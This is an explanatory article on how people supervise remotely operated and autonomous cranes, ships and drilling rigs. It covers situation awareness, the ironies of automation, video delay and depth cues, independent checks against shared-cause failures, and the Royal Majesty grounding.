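# Human oversight of remotely operated and autonomous cranes, ships and drilling rigs

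## Remote and autonomous machines, and the people who supervise them

Many cranes, ships and drilling rigs no longer need a person on the machine, at the controls, the whole time they are working. Remote operation means that an operator runs the machine from a room some distance away. Autonomous functions are parts of the job that software carries out without anyone steering. The people who remain provide human oversight by watching what the machine does and changing it when it goes wrong. Moving them off the machine takes them out of dangerous places and can let one crew look after several machines, but they also see less of the work and may have little to do for long stretches.

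### Cranes, ships and rigs

Container terminals adopted automation early. Stacking cranes, which move containers around the storage yard, began to run automatically in the 1990s. Henriksson, in *Next level remote operations*, a 2018 article from the crane supplier ABB, argued that "remote supervision" had become the better name for the job, because the crane needs a person only for exceptions. The supervisor usually deals with small problems, such as a truck that has parked crooked. The bigger quay cranes, which load and unload the ship, need more manual control. Where a terminal has moved the operator out of the cabin, he or she still controls the lift from a desk, using a joystick and camera images. A container may jam in the ship's hold. Worse, a container may stay locked to the trailer beneath it as the crane begins to hoist, and the operator has to spot this on a screen and stop before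 the trailer leaves the ground.

Offshore cranes on platforms and construction vessels work over a moving deck. The operator spends much of a normal hour timing lifts, waiting for the supply boat below to settle before raising the load. If the hook snags on the boat just as the boat drops with a wave, the load on the crane rises very quickly. The operator must then let rope run out at once or rely on an automatic system to do it.

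For ships, the equivalent of the crane desk is the remote operations centre, from which people away from the ship can operate some or all of its functions. Krogness describes one developed by the SEAMLESS research project in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. In normal running, the shore crew's screens show only the most critical information, so that one crew can follow several ships. When a ship meets a difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens into a full overview of that vessel. If several ships run into trouble at once, responsibility passes to another crew. When trouble interrupts a quiet period, the crew first has to read quickly where the ship is, what is around it and what the automation has already tried.

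Drillers usually still work on site, in a cabin beside the drill floor, but their job has changed. They once worked the brake and throttle by hand. On a modern rig the driller enters targets for how hard to press the bit into the rock, how fast to turn it and how much drilling fluid to pump, and software drives the hoist, motor and pumps to meet them. Normally the driller watches trends and starts the next step. Trouble often begins when slightly more fluid comes back up the well than the pumps are sending down. This may be a kick, an unwanted flow of fluid from the rock into the well. The driller has to stop, check and if necessary close the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of the well, before the flow grows.

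### What is in service in 2026

Small survey vessels are well ahead of cargo ships in operating without a crew aboard. The 24-metre Reach Remote 1 maps and inspects the seabed with nobody aboard. In October 2025 the Norwegian maritime authorities permitted it to work without a support vessel, and it returned to Shell's Ormen Lange field on its own, Marine Technology News reported. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026), by an executive of the survey company Ocean Infinity, describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East, where several uncrewed vessels can work at once under one onshore control centre. Singapore's port authority agreed in August 2026 to run trials with the same company in port waters, according to CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations*. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations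 Centre in Singapore* describes a new centre whose pilots are certified master mariners, and where OMS promises continuous watchkeeping instead of unsupervised autonomy.

*Autonomy Offshore*, an August 2026 market overview by MarineLink, describes large cargo ships that cross oceans without a crew as a longer-term prospect. The best-known cargo vessels supervised from shore are three electric ships in Norway: the container ship Yara Birkeland and the grocery company ASKO's Marit and Therese. Staff at a centre in Horten monitor all three, send engineers out to fix faults and can take over the steering if necessary. The law still requires people on the bridge, though Kongsberg, the technology group behind the project, says Yara Birkeland's crew has shrunk from five to three. Kongsberg Maritime has also run a trial that moved the chief engineer's monitoring ashore, reasoning that much of that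 job was already watching automation.

Approval has come in steps. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* dates the first permission, for shore-based operation of one vessel, to July 2025. Permission for two vessels per operator followed in October, and a trial with three began in February 2026. On the first three-vessel shift, the technician ashore worked with bridge teams on board the ships. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that remote operators supervised an autonomous voyage in June 2026, but that Marit still carried two people who could take control while the ship awaited final approval. A good safety record on these ships is therefore partly due to the people on the bridge, and cannot yet show how a shore supervisor would cope alone.

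Remote quay cranes have been around for longer: Henriksson counted more than a hundred by 2018.

### Who is steering, and when

In manual remote operation, a person steers continuously and the machine moves as commanded. In supervisory control, the person sets goals, monitors the automation and intervenes when needed. Both terms describe what the person does, while "autonomous function" describes the machine. Engineers design such a function to determine its own control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. Supervisory control and autonomous functions usually occur together, because without automation there is little to supervise.

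The division of work between people and software can be quite fine. The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which is voluntary and took effect in July 2026, lists four control actions: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. For example, software might find and classify a nearby boat and leave a person to choose the course.

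One machine can combine all of this in a single job. A ship might steer itself in open water, be steered from shore in a crowded channel and moor with robot arms, while an engineer ashore supervises its batteries throughout. The International Maritime Organization lets the mode of operation change between phases of a voyage, and expects the ship's documents to set out which functions are autonomous, who supervises them and from where. A quay crane can carry a container across to the ship automatically, with the operator controlling the last few metres. A driller may let software run the hoist all morning, then take manual control to free a stuck pipe.

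*Human Factor Issues in Remote Ship Operations*, a 2021 review of research on remote control in shipping and other industries, describes how a ship's onboard system and a shore centre share control. In normal operation, the onboard system carries out its plan and the shore centre only monitors. If another vessel or heavy weather forces a change of plan, the onboard system tries to solve the problem itself. The shore operator can call up more detail, amend the plan or, at any time, take remote control. If the ship loses communication and the automation cannot resolve the problem, the ship enters a fallback state called "fail-to-safe" mode. The review treats the person as the backup for the automation, which makes the handover between them critical.

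An operator overrides a function by taking control of it while it is running autonomously or remotely. Each override changes what the operator has to attend to, and mistakes about the current mode are dangerous. For example, an operator may expect the software to avoid an obstacle when it is only holding a heading.

### Situation awareness

The operator has to know what is going on to step in usefully. The standard account of this situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next.

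A person can fail at one level while succeeding at the ones below it. A crane operator fails at perception if they do not see that one corner of a container is still locked to the trailer. A navigator ashore fails at understanding if they see two sets of lights on a camera feed but do not realize that they belong to a tug and the barge it is towing by cable. A driller fails at projection if they notice the extra flow from the well and correctly suspect a kick, but misjudge how soon it will become hard to control.

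The machine itself is part of the situation, and the International Maritime Organization's definition includes the condition of all relevant systems as well as the surroundings. An operator who can see the sea perfectly but does not know that the steering software is no longer using a sensor understands only part of the situation. In *Five AI paradoxes*, an interview in the journal of Norway's petroleum regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, Endsley cites the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster as a case in which workers on the rig had trouble seeing and understanding its automated systems. The remark is brief and no substitute for the accident investigations, but it places the difficulty at the first two levels, seeing and understanding, which come before prediction.

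### Knowledge and power

An overseer needs enough knowledge to judge the system and enough power to change what it does. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call these epistemic access and causal power in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. An overseer can be unsure about a good deal and still know enough, provided that he or she can recognise the danger and pick an action that averts it. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer no causal power, only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

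Supervisors can easily lack either knowledge of the situation or the power to intervene. When the command link fails, a shore operator may still see two ships closing on each other over the video feed but be unable to act. A crane supervisor whose camera picture has frozen may have a working emergency stop but not know when to use it. The duty roster would still list each of them as the person in charge. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so creates an illusion of control.

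In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) apply the same two conditions to safety-critical industry and use them to distinguish oversight from transparency. Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what the automation has detected, what it is set to do next and what is uncertain. A transparent display helps with knowledge, but operators also need the authority and the controls to act on what it shows. The International Maritime Organization similarly asks that crews and remote operators be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise it and intervene.

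Sterz and colleagues also require the person overseeing the system to have fitting intentions and self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help losing focus. The oversight then fails even if the screens and the stop button work.

### The ironies of automation

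That difficulty is much older than autonomous ships. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and argued that automation can expand the problems with the human operator that it was meant to remove. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, including the hardest one, taking over when the automation fails.

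Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Operators who monitor have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same concern applies to the future of remote shipping, because the master mariners now working ashore qualified under a system built around service at sea.

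Operators also know less about the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no time for this and must act on minimal information.

Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is faulty. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, no person can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and where human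 judgement was too weak for the job in the first place, Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a control system steadily corrects for a weakening thruster, the thruster will seem to work normally until the system can no longer compensate.

Bainbridge's suggestions included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The last irony is that the systems that fail least may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

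*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research and does not report a new experiment. Later researchers tested the idea as the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have not been steering lose skill and up-to-date knowledge of the situation, and so do worse when they suddenly have to take over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the experimenters measured how they coped with several automation failures. Such research has linked poor situation awareness to slower decisions after a failure, and has found that how much awareness people lose depends heavily on how much control they keep while the automation runs.

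Endsley concluded in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more reliable and robust the automation, the lower the operators' situation awareness, and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed. Better engineering therefore does not obviously help as long as people are expected to handle the remaining failures. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley found that Bainbridge's warnings still hold for automation based on AI.

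In a 2021 conference paper excerpted in the magazine Hansa, Thomas Porathe expects boredom to be the greater risk for remote ship operators once the technology matures, because they will spend week after week watching vessels that work well. When alarms do sound, the same operator may be overwhelmed with information while trying to catch up. In *The MASS Code*, a July 2026 commentary, Ramidi proposes training remote crews more on difficult handovers, with degraded sensors and intermittent links, and less on ideal voyages.

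The problem should be worse in some jobs than in others. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in controlling the process and thinking about it. By that reasoning, a stacking-crane supervisor who clears exceptions all day stays in practice, at least for the common ones. A driller handles the machinery daily but may go a long time without a serious kick. A navigator ashore, watching a ship that almost never needs help, is closest to the operator Bainbridge had in mind.

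## What a remote operator can see, hear and feel

An operator in a crane cabin or on a ship's bridge notices a lot without trying, such as the floor shaking, an engine changing pitch or something moving at the edge of the window. Operators in a control room get only what somebody has chosen to measure and send. Most of it is video, which passes through several stages between the lens and the eye, and each stage can remove, delay or distort part of it.

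### From the lens to the eye

The camera limits what a remote operator can see. A 720p camera produces an image 1,280 pixels wide. If it covers a view 60 degrees across, each pixel spans a little under a metre at a distance of one kilometre, so a five-metre boat is about six pixels long. A person with normal eyesight standing next to the camera could make out detail roughly three times finer. Zooming in recovers the detail but narrows the view. The camera's position is also fixed, so the operator can't lean over to look past an obstruction as a person in a cabin can.

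Software then adjusts the picture, for example by joining the views from several cameras into one panorama or by steadying the image. Both help, but an object close to a join may appear twice or partly vanish, and a steadied picture no longer shows how much the ship is rolling.

The video is then compressed. Raw colour video at 720p and 30 frames a second is about 660 megabits per second. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), an experiment with a remotely driven road vehicle, the video stream used about 1.4 megabits per second. Codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video, reduce the data by sending mostly the changes between frames and discarding fine detail. Thin ropes, small ripples and anything faint against its background lose clarity first.

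Smirnov and Tomforde (2024) tested video streaming from a remotely controlled ship over a 5G network and got the best results with H.264, a long-established codec, compressed by dedicated hardware. They also compared ways of adjusting the stream to the state of the connection, and in a test scenario a method based on machine learning beat the standard one on data rate, delay and lost packets. Such adjustment keeps the picture moving when the signal weakens, but the operator sees less detail.

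The network adds its own delay and loses some data. Bokern (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, measured both for remote ship control. Control requests took an average of about 280 milliseconds over one provider's 5G network and 625 over another provider's LTE, the older 4G standard. Video from two cameras arrived only 20 to 45 milliseconds later on LTE than on 5G, but LTE lost more than a fifth of the video packets, compared with 3 or 4% on 5G. A low delay therefore does not guarantee a usable picture. With a second control station on the LTE link, the connection failed completely. A ship needs a fallback state for when it loses its connection.

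The monitor adds very little delay, since at 60 images a second it shows a new one every 17 milliseconds. Finding the right screen is the problem at this stage. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) describes a remote operations centre with up to 13 screens per workstation, spread over mismatched systems. *ROC architecture framework* (Gernez, Mallam and colleagues) notes that the maritime industry still lacks dedicated design guidelines for these centres.

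### Depth on a flat screen

Operators in a cabin judge distance partly from the slightly different view each eye gets, and partly from how near objects shift against far ones when they move their heads. A flat screen provides neither cue, because both eyes see the same picture and it doesn't change when the operator's head moves. Remote operators still have perspective, shadows, the apparent size of objects and the way near objects cover far ones, but these are often not enough to lower a container onto a stack.

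One remedy is to draw the missing cues onto the video. In *Evaluating Graphical User Interfaces for Improving Depth Perception with Remote Crane Operators*, Sitompul and Harju (2024) tested three such aids with seven professional remote crane operators. Each operator moved ten containers with each aid and ten with none. One aid drew a shadow of the load or of the spreader, the frame that grips the container. Another drew four perspective lines from its edges. The third, an "x-ray" view, outlined the container and made it semi-transparent so that operators could see what lay beneath. With the shadow or the lines, operators finished faster, stacked more accurately and had fewer collisions than with plain video. They also rated the workload lower and the usability higher. Sitompul and Harju did not report the same improvement for the x-ray view. The sample is small, but professional crane operators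 are hard to recruit, and most experiments on crane displays use people who don't operate cranes professionally.

The result makes sense, at least for the shadow. The gap between a load and its shadow closes as the load comes down, which shows the operator how high the load is, something flat video otherwise lacks.

Another remedy is to restore the two-eyed view with a headset. The Swedish forestry research institute Skogforsk tested this on a forwarder, a machine that loads logs with a crane. *Remotely controlled forwarder crane with VR can be operated despite delays* reports that people using the headset performed about as well as from the machine's cabin, though their depth perception was less accurate and the crane occasionally appeared to jump by one or two metres.

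Headsets did less well for fine positioning in tests at the Finnish research centre VTT. *Early-Stage User Experience Design of the Remote Operation Concept* (Helin, Alesani and colleagues, 2024) describes two prototype controls for a reach stacker, a truck with a long arm that lifts containers, each tested on four people. The first put the operator inside a virtual copy of the harbour. Testers found it useful for driving and for looking at the machine from different positions, but not for lining up the locks on the spreader with the holes in the container's corners, and some disliked wearing the headset. The second used large displays, with graphics over the camera picture marking the container's corners, its centre of mass and people nearby. The average usability score rose from 59 to 70 out of 100, from marginal to just acceptable, though four testers are too few to settle the matter.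 Testers wanted the cabin camera moved because the cabin's corners blocked the view, and they expected switching between cameras during a lift to be hard.

Camera positions are harder to choose on ships that carry their own cranes, because the best place depends partly on where the cargo stands. *Enhancing Situational Awareness for Remote Control of Ship Cranes* (2024) describes a simulator for trying out sensor arrangements before installing them. The evaluation so far relies on feedback from one crane expert, so the proposed arrangements still need testing.

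### Sound, smell and motion

Remote operators also lose peripheral vision of the site, because an ordinary monitor fills only a small part of the visual field. They will not notice a person walking up beside the machine unless a camera covers that spot and they happen to be looking at its picture. Adding cameras fills the gaps in coverage, but someone still has to scan the pictures.

Remote operators also lose non-visual information. Man and Persson, who work for ABB, interviewed and observed 44 maritime professionals around Nordic ferries, 27 with navigation backgrounds and 17 in engineering or technical roles. Engineers described noticing faults by an odd sound or smell, such as burning insulation, before any reading crossed an alarm threshold. These sounds and smells don't reach a control room, where the engineer has only sensor readings, which may still look normal. Navigators missed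 the ship's motion in a swell and their informal contact with nearby vessels.

*Human Factor Issues in Remote Ship Operations* discusses what some researchers call harmony, a ship handler's continual adjustment of the ship to wind and sea. The review reports that operators ashore, who lack that feel for the ship, need more time to build situation awareness before they act. Crane operators lose a similar feel when they work remotely. In a cabin that travels with the trolley, the carriage that carries the load along the boom, an operator feels each acceleration and can anticipate the swing that follows. An operator at a desk can only see the swing on a screen.

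Designers can restore some of the sensory cues that remote operators lose. Helin and colleagues gave their second prototype an engine sound that changed with speed and load, and a beep that quickened as the machine approached an obstacle. But engine noise generated from speed and load will sound normal even when a bearing is failing, whereas a microphone beside the engine might pick up the fault.

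These losses may lead to worse decisions. In *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels*, Adnan, Wang and Perera (2024) used a simulation of navigation from shore to show that operators may fail to make the best decision in complex surroundings because their situation awareness is limited. They concluded that the shore centre should give operators support aimed specifically at situation awareness. The simulation shows that the problem can arise, but it is weak evidence of how often it would arise with experienced crews on real routes.

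### Delay in metres and seconds

The distance a machine covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. If the picture is 0.25 seconds old, a crane trolley moving at 4 metres per second is 1 metre beyond where it appears on the screen. A ship at 10 knots, about 5.1 metres per second, moves about 2.6 metres in half a second.

The total delay includes the time the operator's command takes to travel back, as well as the age of the picture. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* measured both for a road vehicle on 5G. The picture took 193 milliseconds to get from the camera to the operator's screen, and the vehicle took 306 milliseconds to respond to a steering movement, for a total of 499. About 60% of that delay was on the command side, so a faster camera or codec would leave most of it in place. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*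 (2025) reports a similar 202 milliseconds for the picture, and concludes from it that remote driving was safe below about 20 km/h. A trolley at full speed travels 2 metres in half a second, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts and the brakes take hold.

Port cranes can avoid the delay a mobile network adds by using a fibre-optic cable. Ships can't use a cable, and far from land they depend on satellites. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down, so the picture and the command together take about half a second, before any delay from the equipment. Remote steering is still possible, and in 2017 the engineering company Wärtsilä used a satellite link from the United States to manoeuvre an 80-metre supply vessel off Scotland. Satellites in low orbit shorten the signal's trip considerably.

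For small swings, a hanging load completes one full swing in a time T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the rope and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. On 30 metres of rope, that is about 11 seconds. To calm the swing, the operator accelerates the trolley in the direction the load is moving. A late correction is less effective, one that comes a quarter of a full swing late does not calm the load at all, and one that comes later than that makes the swing bigger.

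A load on 30 metres of rope takes about 11 seconds to complete a swing, so a half-second delay reduces the calming effect of the operator's corrections by only about 4%. On 5 metres of rope, a swing takes 4.5 seconds and the same delay reduces the effect by nearly a quarter. The operator's reaction time adds to the delay. Skilled operators anticipate the swing and so do better than these figures suggest, but the effect of rope length explains why the same connection can feel fine at one moment of a lift and awkward at another.

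### Steering through a delay, and supervising through one

Fahlén, Sitompul and Lindell (2023), in *Evaluating Graphical User Interfaces for Handling Latency in Remote Crane Operation*, measured how delay affects manual control. Twenty people used a simulated yard crane to stack ten containers per run, with delays of 0, 500 and 800 milliseconds. With a plain display, the job took an average of 315 seconds without delay, 425 seconds at 500 milliseconds and 495 seconds at 800 milliseconds. The average placement error rose from about 38 to 51 centimetres per container, and collisions rose from 1.6 to 2.9 per run. The researchers ran statistical tests on the differences between displays but not between delays, and none of the participants was a crane operator, so the figures are better evidence that delay worsens performance than of how much it does so.

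People working through a delay tend to make one small input, wait to see the result and only then make the next. Fahlén and colleagues tested two display aids that might have reduced this waiting. One was a "ghost", a semi-transparent copy of the spreader that moved at once, showing where the real one was about to go. The other was a set of arrows that lit up when the crane carried out a command. Neither gave a significant benefit, and nine of the twenty participants liked the plain display best. Some said that the ghost blocked their view or that they confused it with the real spreader. Perhaps the ghost did not help because it was a second object to follow, unlike Sitompul and Harju's shadow, which belongs to the load the operator is already watching.

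The delay in this simulator was constant, but the delay on real connections varies. Fahlén and colleagues cite earlier research in which people adapted more easily to a steady delay than to a changing one. They also cite experiments in which remote driving got worse once the delay reached 300 milliseconds, and one on forestry machinery in which people began to feel discomfort above 400. Skogforsk found no loss of performance with a delay 100 milliseconds longer than it expects from a 4G connection. The acceptable delay probably depends on how fast the machine moves and how precise the job is.

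The delay that remote operators of ships can tolerate varies widely. *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship's Collision in Re-Mote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships* simulated a 172-metre cargo ship to estimate how much delay would end in a collision, and the averages ran from 12 seconds to more than 8 minutes. The remote pilotage specialists in Man and Persson's study thought that anything beyond about one second might be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvring. These findings are compatible because a large ship in open water takes so long to turn that a few seconds change little, while a navigator bringing a ferry alongside makes a stream of small corrections, each based on the result of the last.

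Delay affects manual steering more than supervision. A person who steers is part of a feedback loop, and each correction is based on an old picture and arrives late. The operator may correct an error that has already gone, and then have to correct for that too. In supervisory control, that loop runs on board the machine. The supervisor sends a new route or target across the network only once, and a half-second delay hardly matters to a decision that takes a minute.

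Delay still affects supervisors, because an emergency stop arrives as late as any other command. They may also have to take over the steering at short notice, over a connection that was good enough for watching the ship but may be too slow or patchy for controlling it.

### The Prometheus workstation

Gusev and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tried to give remote operators as much as they could of what a navigator perceives on board. *Situation awareness by design*, a news report from the Norwegian industry network Ocean Autonomy Cluster, describes their workstation, Prometheus, which they presented at a conference in 2025. The workstation began as a single screen in a van. After seven rounds of design, it had become a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, slightly wider than a person's field of view when looking straight ahead. Sounds come from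 the direction of their source, and the operator feels feedback through the controls.

The design shows the operator the surroundings as one continuous view, so he or she does not have to piece them together from separate camera windows. It is meant for both direct steering and supervision. In related work on shared control, the NTNU researcher Andreas Gudahl Tufte wants software to steady and guide the vessel while the operator keeps authority over it. This depends on the operator always knowing how much of the steering he or she is doing.

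The team revised each version using operator feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements, and tried the workstation with milliAmpere1, NTNU's small autonomous ferry. Visitors to the conference also helped evaluate it. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster, the panoramic view, directional sound, physical feedback and simpler controls substantially improved situation awareness and reduced mental load. It gave no figures for either improvement and didn't separate the effects of the features, so a company that can afford only one has little basis for choosing. A small ferry is also easier to oversee than a large ship in traffic.

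### What a control room improves

Remote operation can give the operator some views that a cabin cannot. Cameras can be placed directly above the container, behind the machine and at ground level, all at the same time. People who tested Helin and colleagues' second prototype found the top-down camera useful alongside the cabin view, but saw less value in a bird's-eye picture from a drone.

Comfort is the other clear gain. Skogforsk's participants particularly liked being rid of vibration and noise. Holmgren, a product manager at ABB, argues in *Remotely controlled quay cranes* that an upright seat away from the moving trolley can eliminate common back problems and greatly cut the cost of sick leave. These supplier's claims are plausible as far as the jolting of a trolley cabin is concerned, but Man and Persson also heard concerns about long shifts spent sitting still in front of screens.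 Remote operators also no longer feel the trolley accelerate, because they sensed that through the same forces that hurt their backs.

An operator in a control room can ask the person at the next desk to look at an unclear picture or take over for a moment. But at one centre that Man and Persson visited, engineers spent a lot of time working out with the crew what was happening on board. If they had been in the same room on the ship, a gesture or a few words would often have been enough.

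The evidence on productivity is weaker than the marketing suggests. Holmgren reports that ABB and a terminal in Panama set out to prove that operators could be as productive in a fixed cabin as in a moving one, and succeeded. This is a claim of equal productivity, not higher, and it comes from the company selling the equipment. The fixed cabin in that phase was also still on the crane's leg, so the result doesn't show how productive an operator is at a desk in an office.

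Terminals are moving their crane operators indoors. In August 2026 an Australian court allowed the port company DP World to transfer its quay-crane operators in Fremantle from their cabs to a nearby office, according to Vertikal's *A win for remote crane operation* (2026). DP World already has a similar arrangement for 22 cranes in Busan, South Korea. The union had argued that the move amounted to automation under its labour agreement. DP World replied that the same operators would still steer by hand with the same joysticks, and that it would not cut their number. The operators will also have camera feeds and software to assist them, but the court was not asked to decide how well these replace the view from the cab.

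## How an operator can independently check the machine's state and awareness

Better cameras and screens show a remote operator more of the scene, but the operator must also check whether the automation is representing it correctly. This check must be independent, meaning that it does not rely on the same sensors or software as the machine. Otherwise, a single fault can give both the automation and the operator wrong information, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

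### Three separate questions

An operator has three things to check: whether the machine is healthy and in the mode it reports, whether it has detected and correctly classified what is around it, and whether the machine's data and the operator's own beliefs match actual conditions. The second check concerns the machine's awareness, which here means what the automation has detected, how it has classified it and what it predicts will happen. The term does not imply consciousness.

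A good answer to one question does not settle the others. A ship in perfect working order may fail to detect a kayak, or it may detect every nearby boat and still run onto a sandbank because its position estimate is wrong.

| Question | Evidence on a ship | Evidence on a container crane |
|---|---|---|
| Is the machine healthy and in the mode it reports? | Rudder angle and propeller speed, measured at the rudder and shaft; whether the ship turns and slows as ordered; a mode display on board that matches the one ashore | Trolley and hoist positions from a second sensor; a brake test; whether a small command from the desk has the expected effect |
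| Has it detected and correctly classified what is around it? | Unprocessed camera and radar pictures; positions that other ships broadcast; reports from a lookout or a coastal traffic centre | Unprocessed video of the truck lane and the stack; a separate laser scanner; a word with the truck driver |
| Is the world as both machine and operator believe? | Water depth compared with the chart; bearings to landmarks; a second positioning system | Measured weight compared with declared weight; the real height of the stack compared with the terminal's database; a view of the trailer's wheels |

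A machine's behaviour is usually better evidence of its health than a status light, because faulty software may also control the light. If the rudder sensor shows 10 degrees to starboard and the compass shows the ship turning to starboard, the two measurements support each other. On a crane, the operator can command a small movement and watch how the load moves.

Mistakes are hardest to discover when the operator and the machine rely on the same information, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. If a terminal's database lists an occupied yard slot as empty, the crane plans its move from that entry, and the supervisor's screen also shows the slot as empty. A laser that measured the height of the stack before the crane lowered its load would reveal the mistake. Similarly, when a container is still locked to its trailer, the crane's sensors correctly report that the spreader has gripped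 the container, but this doesn't show that the trailer is still attached. A camera at wheel height would show the trailer lifting, and the load would weigh more than the weight listed in the paperwork.

### When the screen and the automation agree

Automated ships typically use fusion software, which merges the readings of several sensors into one picture. The automation steers by that picture, and the operator's screen may show the same one. If the software discards the faint radar echo of a small boat as noise, the ship does not steer around the boat and the operator sees open water. The screen and the ship's behaviour match because both result from the same mistake, so their agreement is very little evidence that the picture is correct. A transparent display helps when the software has labelled a barge as a buoy and the operator can see the barge, but even a very transparent one cannot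 show a boat that the software has discarded.

Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to the oil and gas industry in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report by the assurance company DNV for Norway's petroleum regulator. The industry relies on barriers, such as a human override or an automatic shutdown, that take effect once something has gone wrong. Somebody or something has to detect the problem first, and if software caused it, the means of detection must be completely independent of that software. Markussen and colleagues warn that a software fault or bad data can distort the operator's decisions as well as the automation's. The operator can't count on an alarm either, because an algorithm in a situation it was not trained for may give a wrong answer without any sign of trouble.

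Identical sensors protect against a random defect in one of them, but they are not independent, because a single cause such as weather can affect them all. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked all three of its airspeed probes.

An operator catches far fewer of the automation's misses when the same problem affects both. Suppose the automation misses 1 obstacle in 100, and the operator, working from separate information, misses 1 in 10 of those. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all obstacles, or 10 in 10,000. Now suppose half of the automation's misses have a cause that also hides the obstacle from the operator, such as a dirty lens or an echo that the software has deleted. The operator misses all of that half and a tenth of the rest, so the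 joint miss rate rises to 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055, or 55 in 10,000.

In this illustrative example, an operator who never overlooked anything visible on the screen would only lower the joint rate from 0.55% to 0.5%, so more training and closer attention would achieve little. Cutting the proportion of the automation's misses that come from shared causes from half to a fifth would lower the joint rate to 0.28%, even with the same imperfect operator.

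A company is unlikely to know what share of misses its system and operators have in common. Some overlap can remain even when they use separate equipment, since a low, dark boat in fog is hard for both cameras and people to see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs as they happen, from systemic oversight, in which developers review performance over many tasks. Estimating the overlap falls under systemic oversight because it requires a long record of cases. The record also needs an independent source, such as a coastal radar, since a boat that both the automation and the operator missed will not appear in either's log.

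### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The weather was clear, and the compass, radar and engines all worked. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation of the accident as *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

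Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a known starting point using course and speed. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small display in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had never connected the output for a louder external alarm. The receiver kept sending the autopilot plausible positions flagged as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the flag. The autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current, and the ship drifted slowly west-southwest while the main console showed it on course.

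The autopilot had an alarm for this kind of trouble, which sounded if the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed from the GPS receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But both devices used the same compass and speed log. Once the receiver was also working by dead reckoning, they calculated essentially the same position from the same inputs, and the alarm stayed silent for the rest of the voyage. The alarm had worked in earlier GPS faults, when a disturbed signal made the position jump about, and the officers probably learned from those episodes that no alarm meant a good position.

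The human checks also depended on the failed GPS receiver. The master required officers to plot the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the receiver. When the master came to the bridge, he compared the chart with the map on the radar screen, and the two agreed because both showed the position from that receiver.

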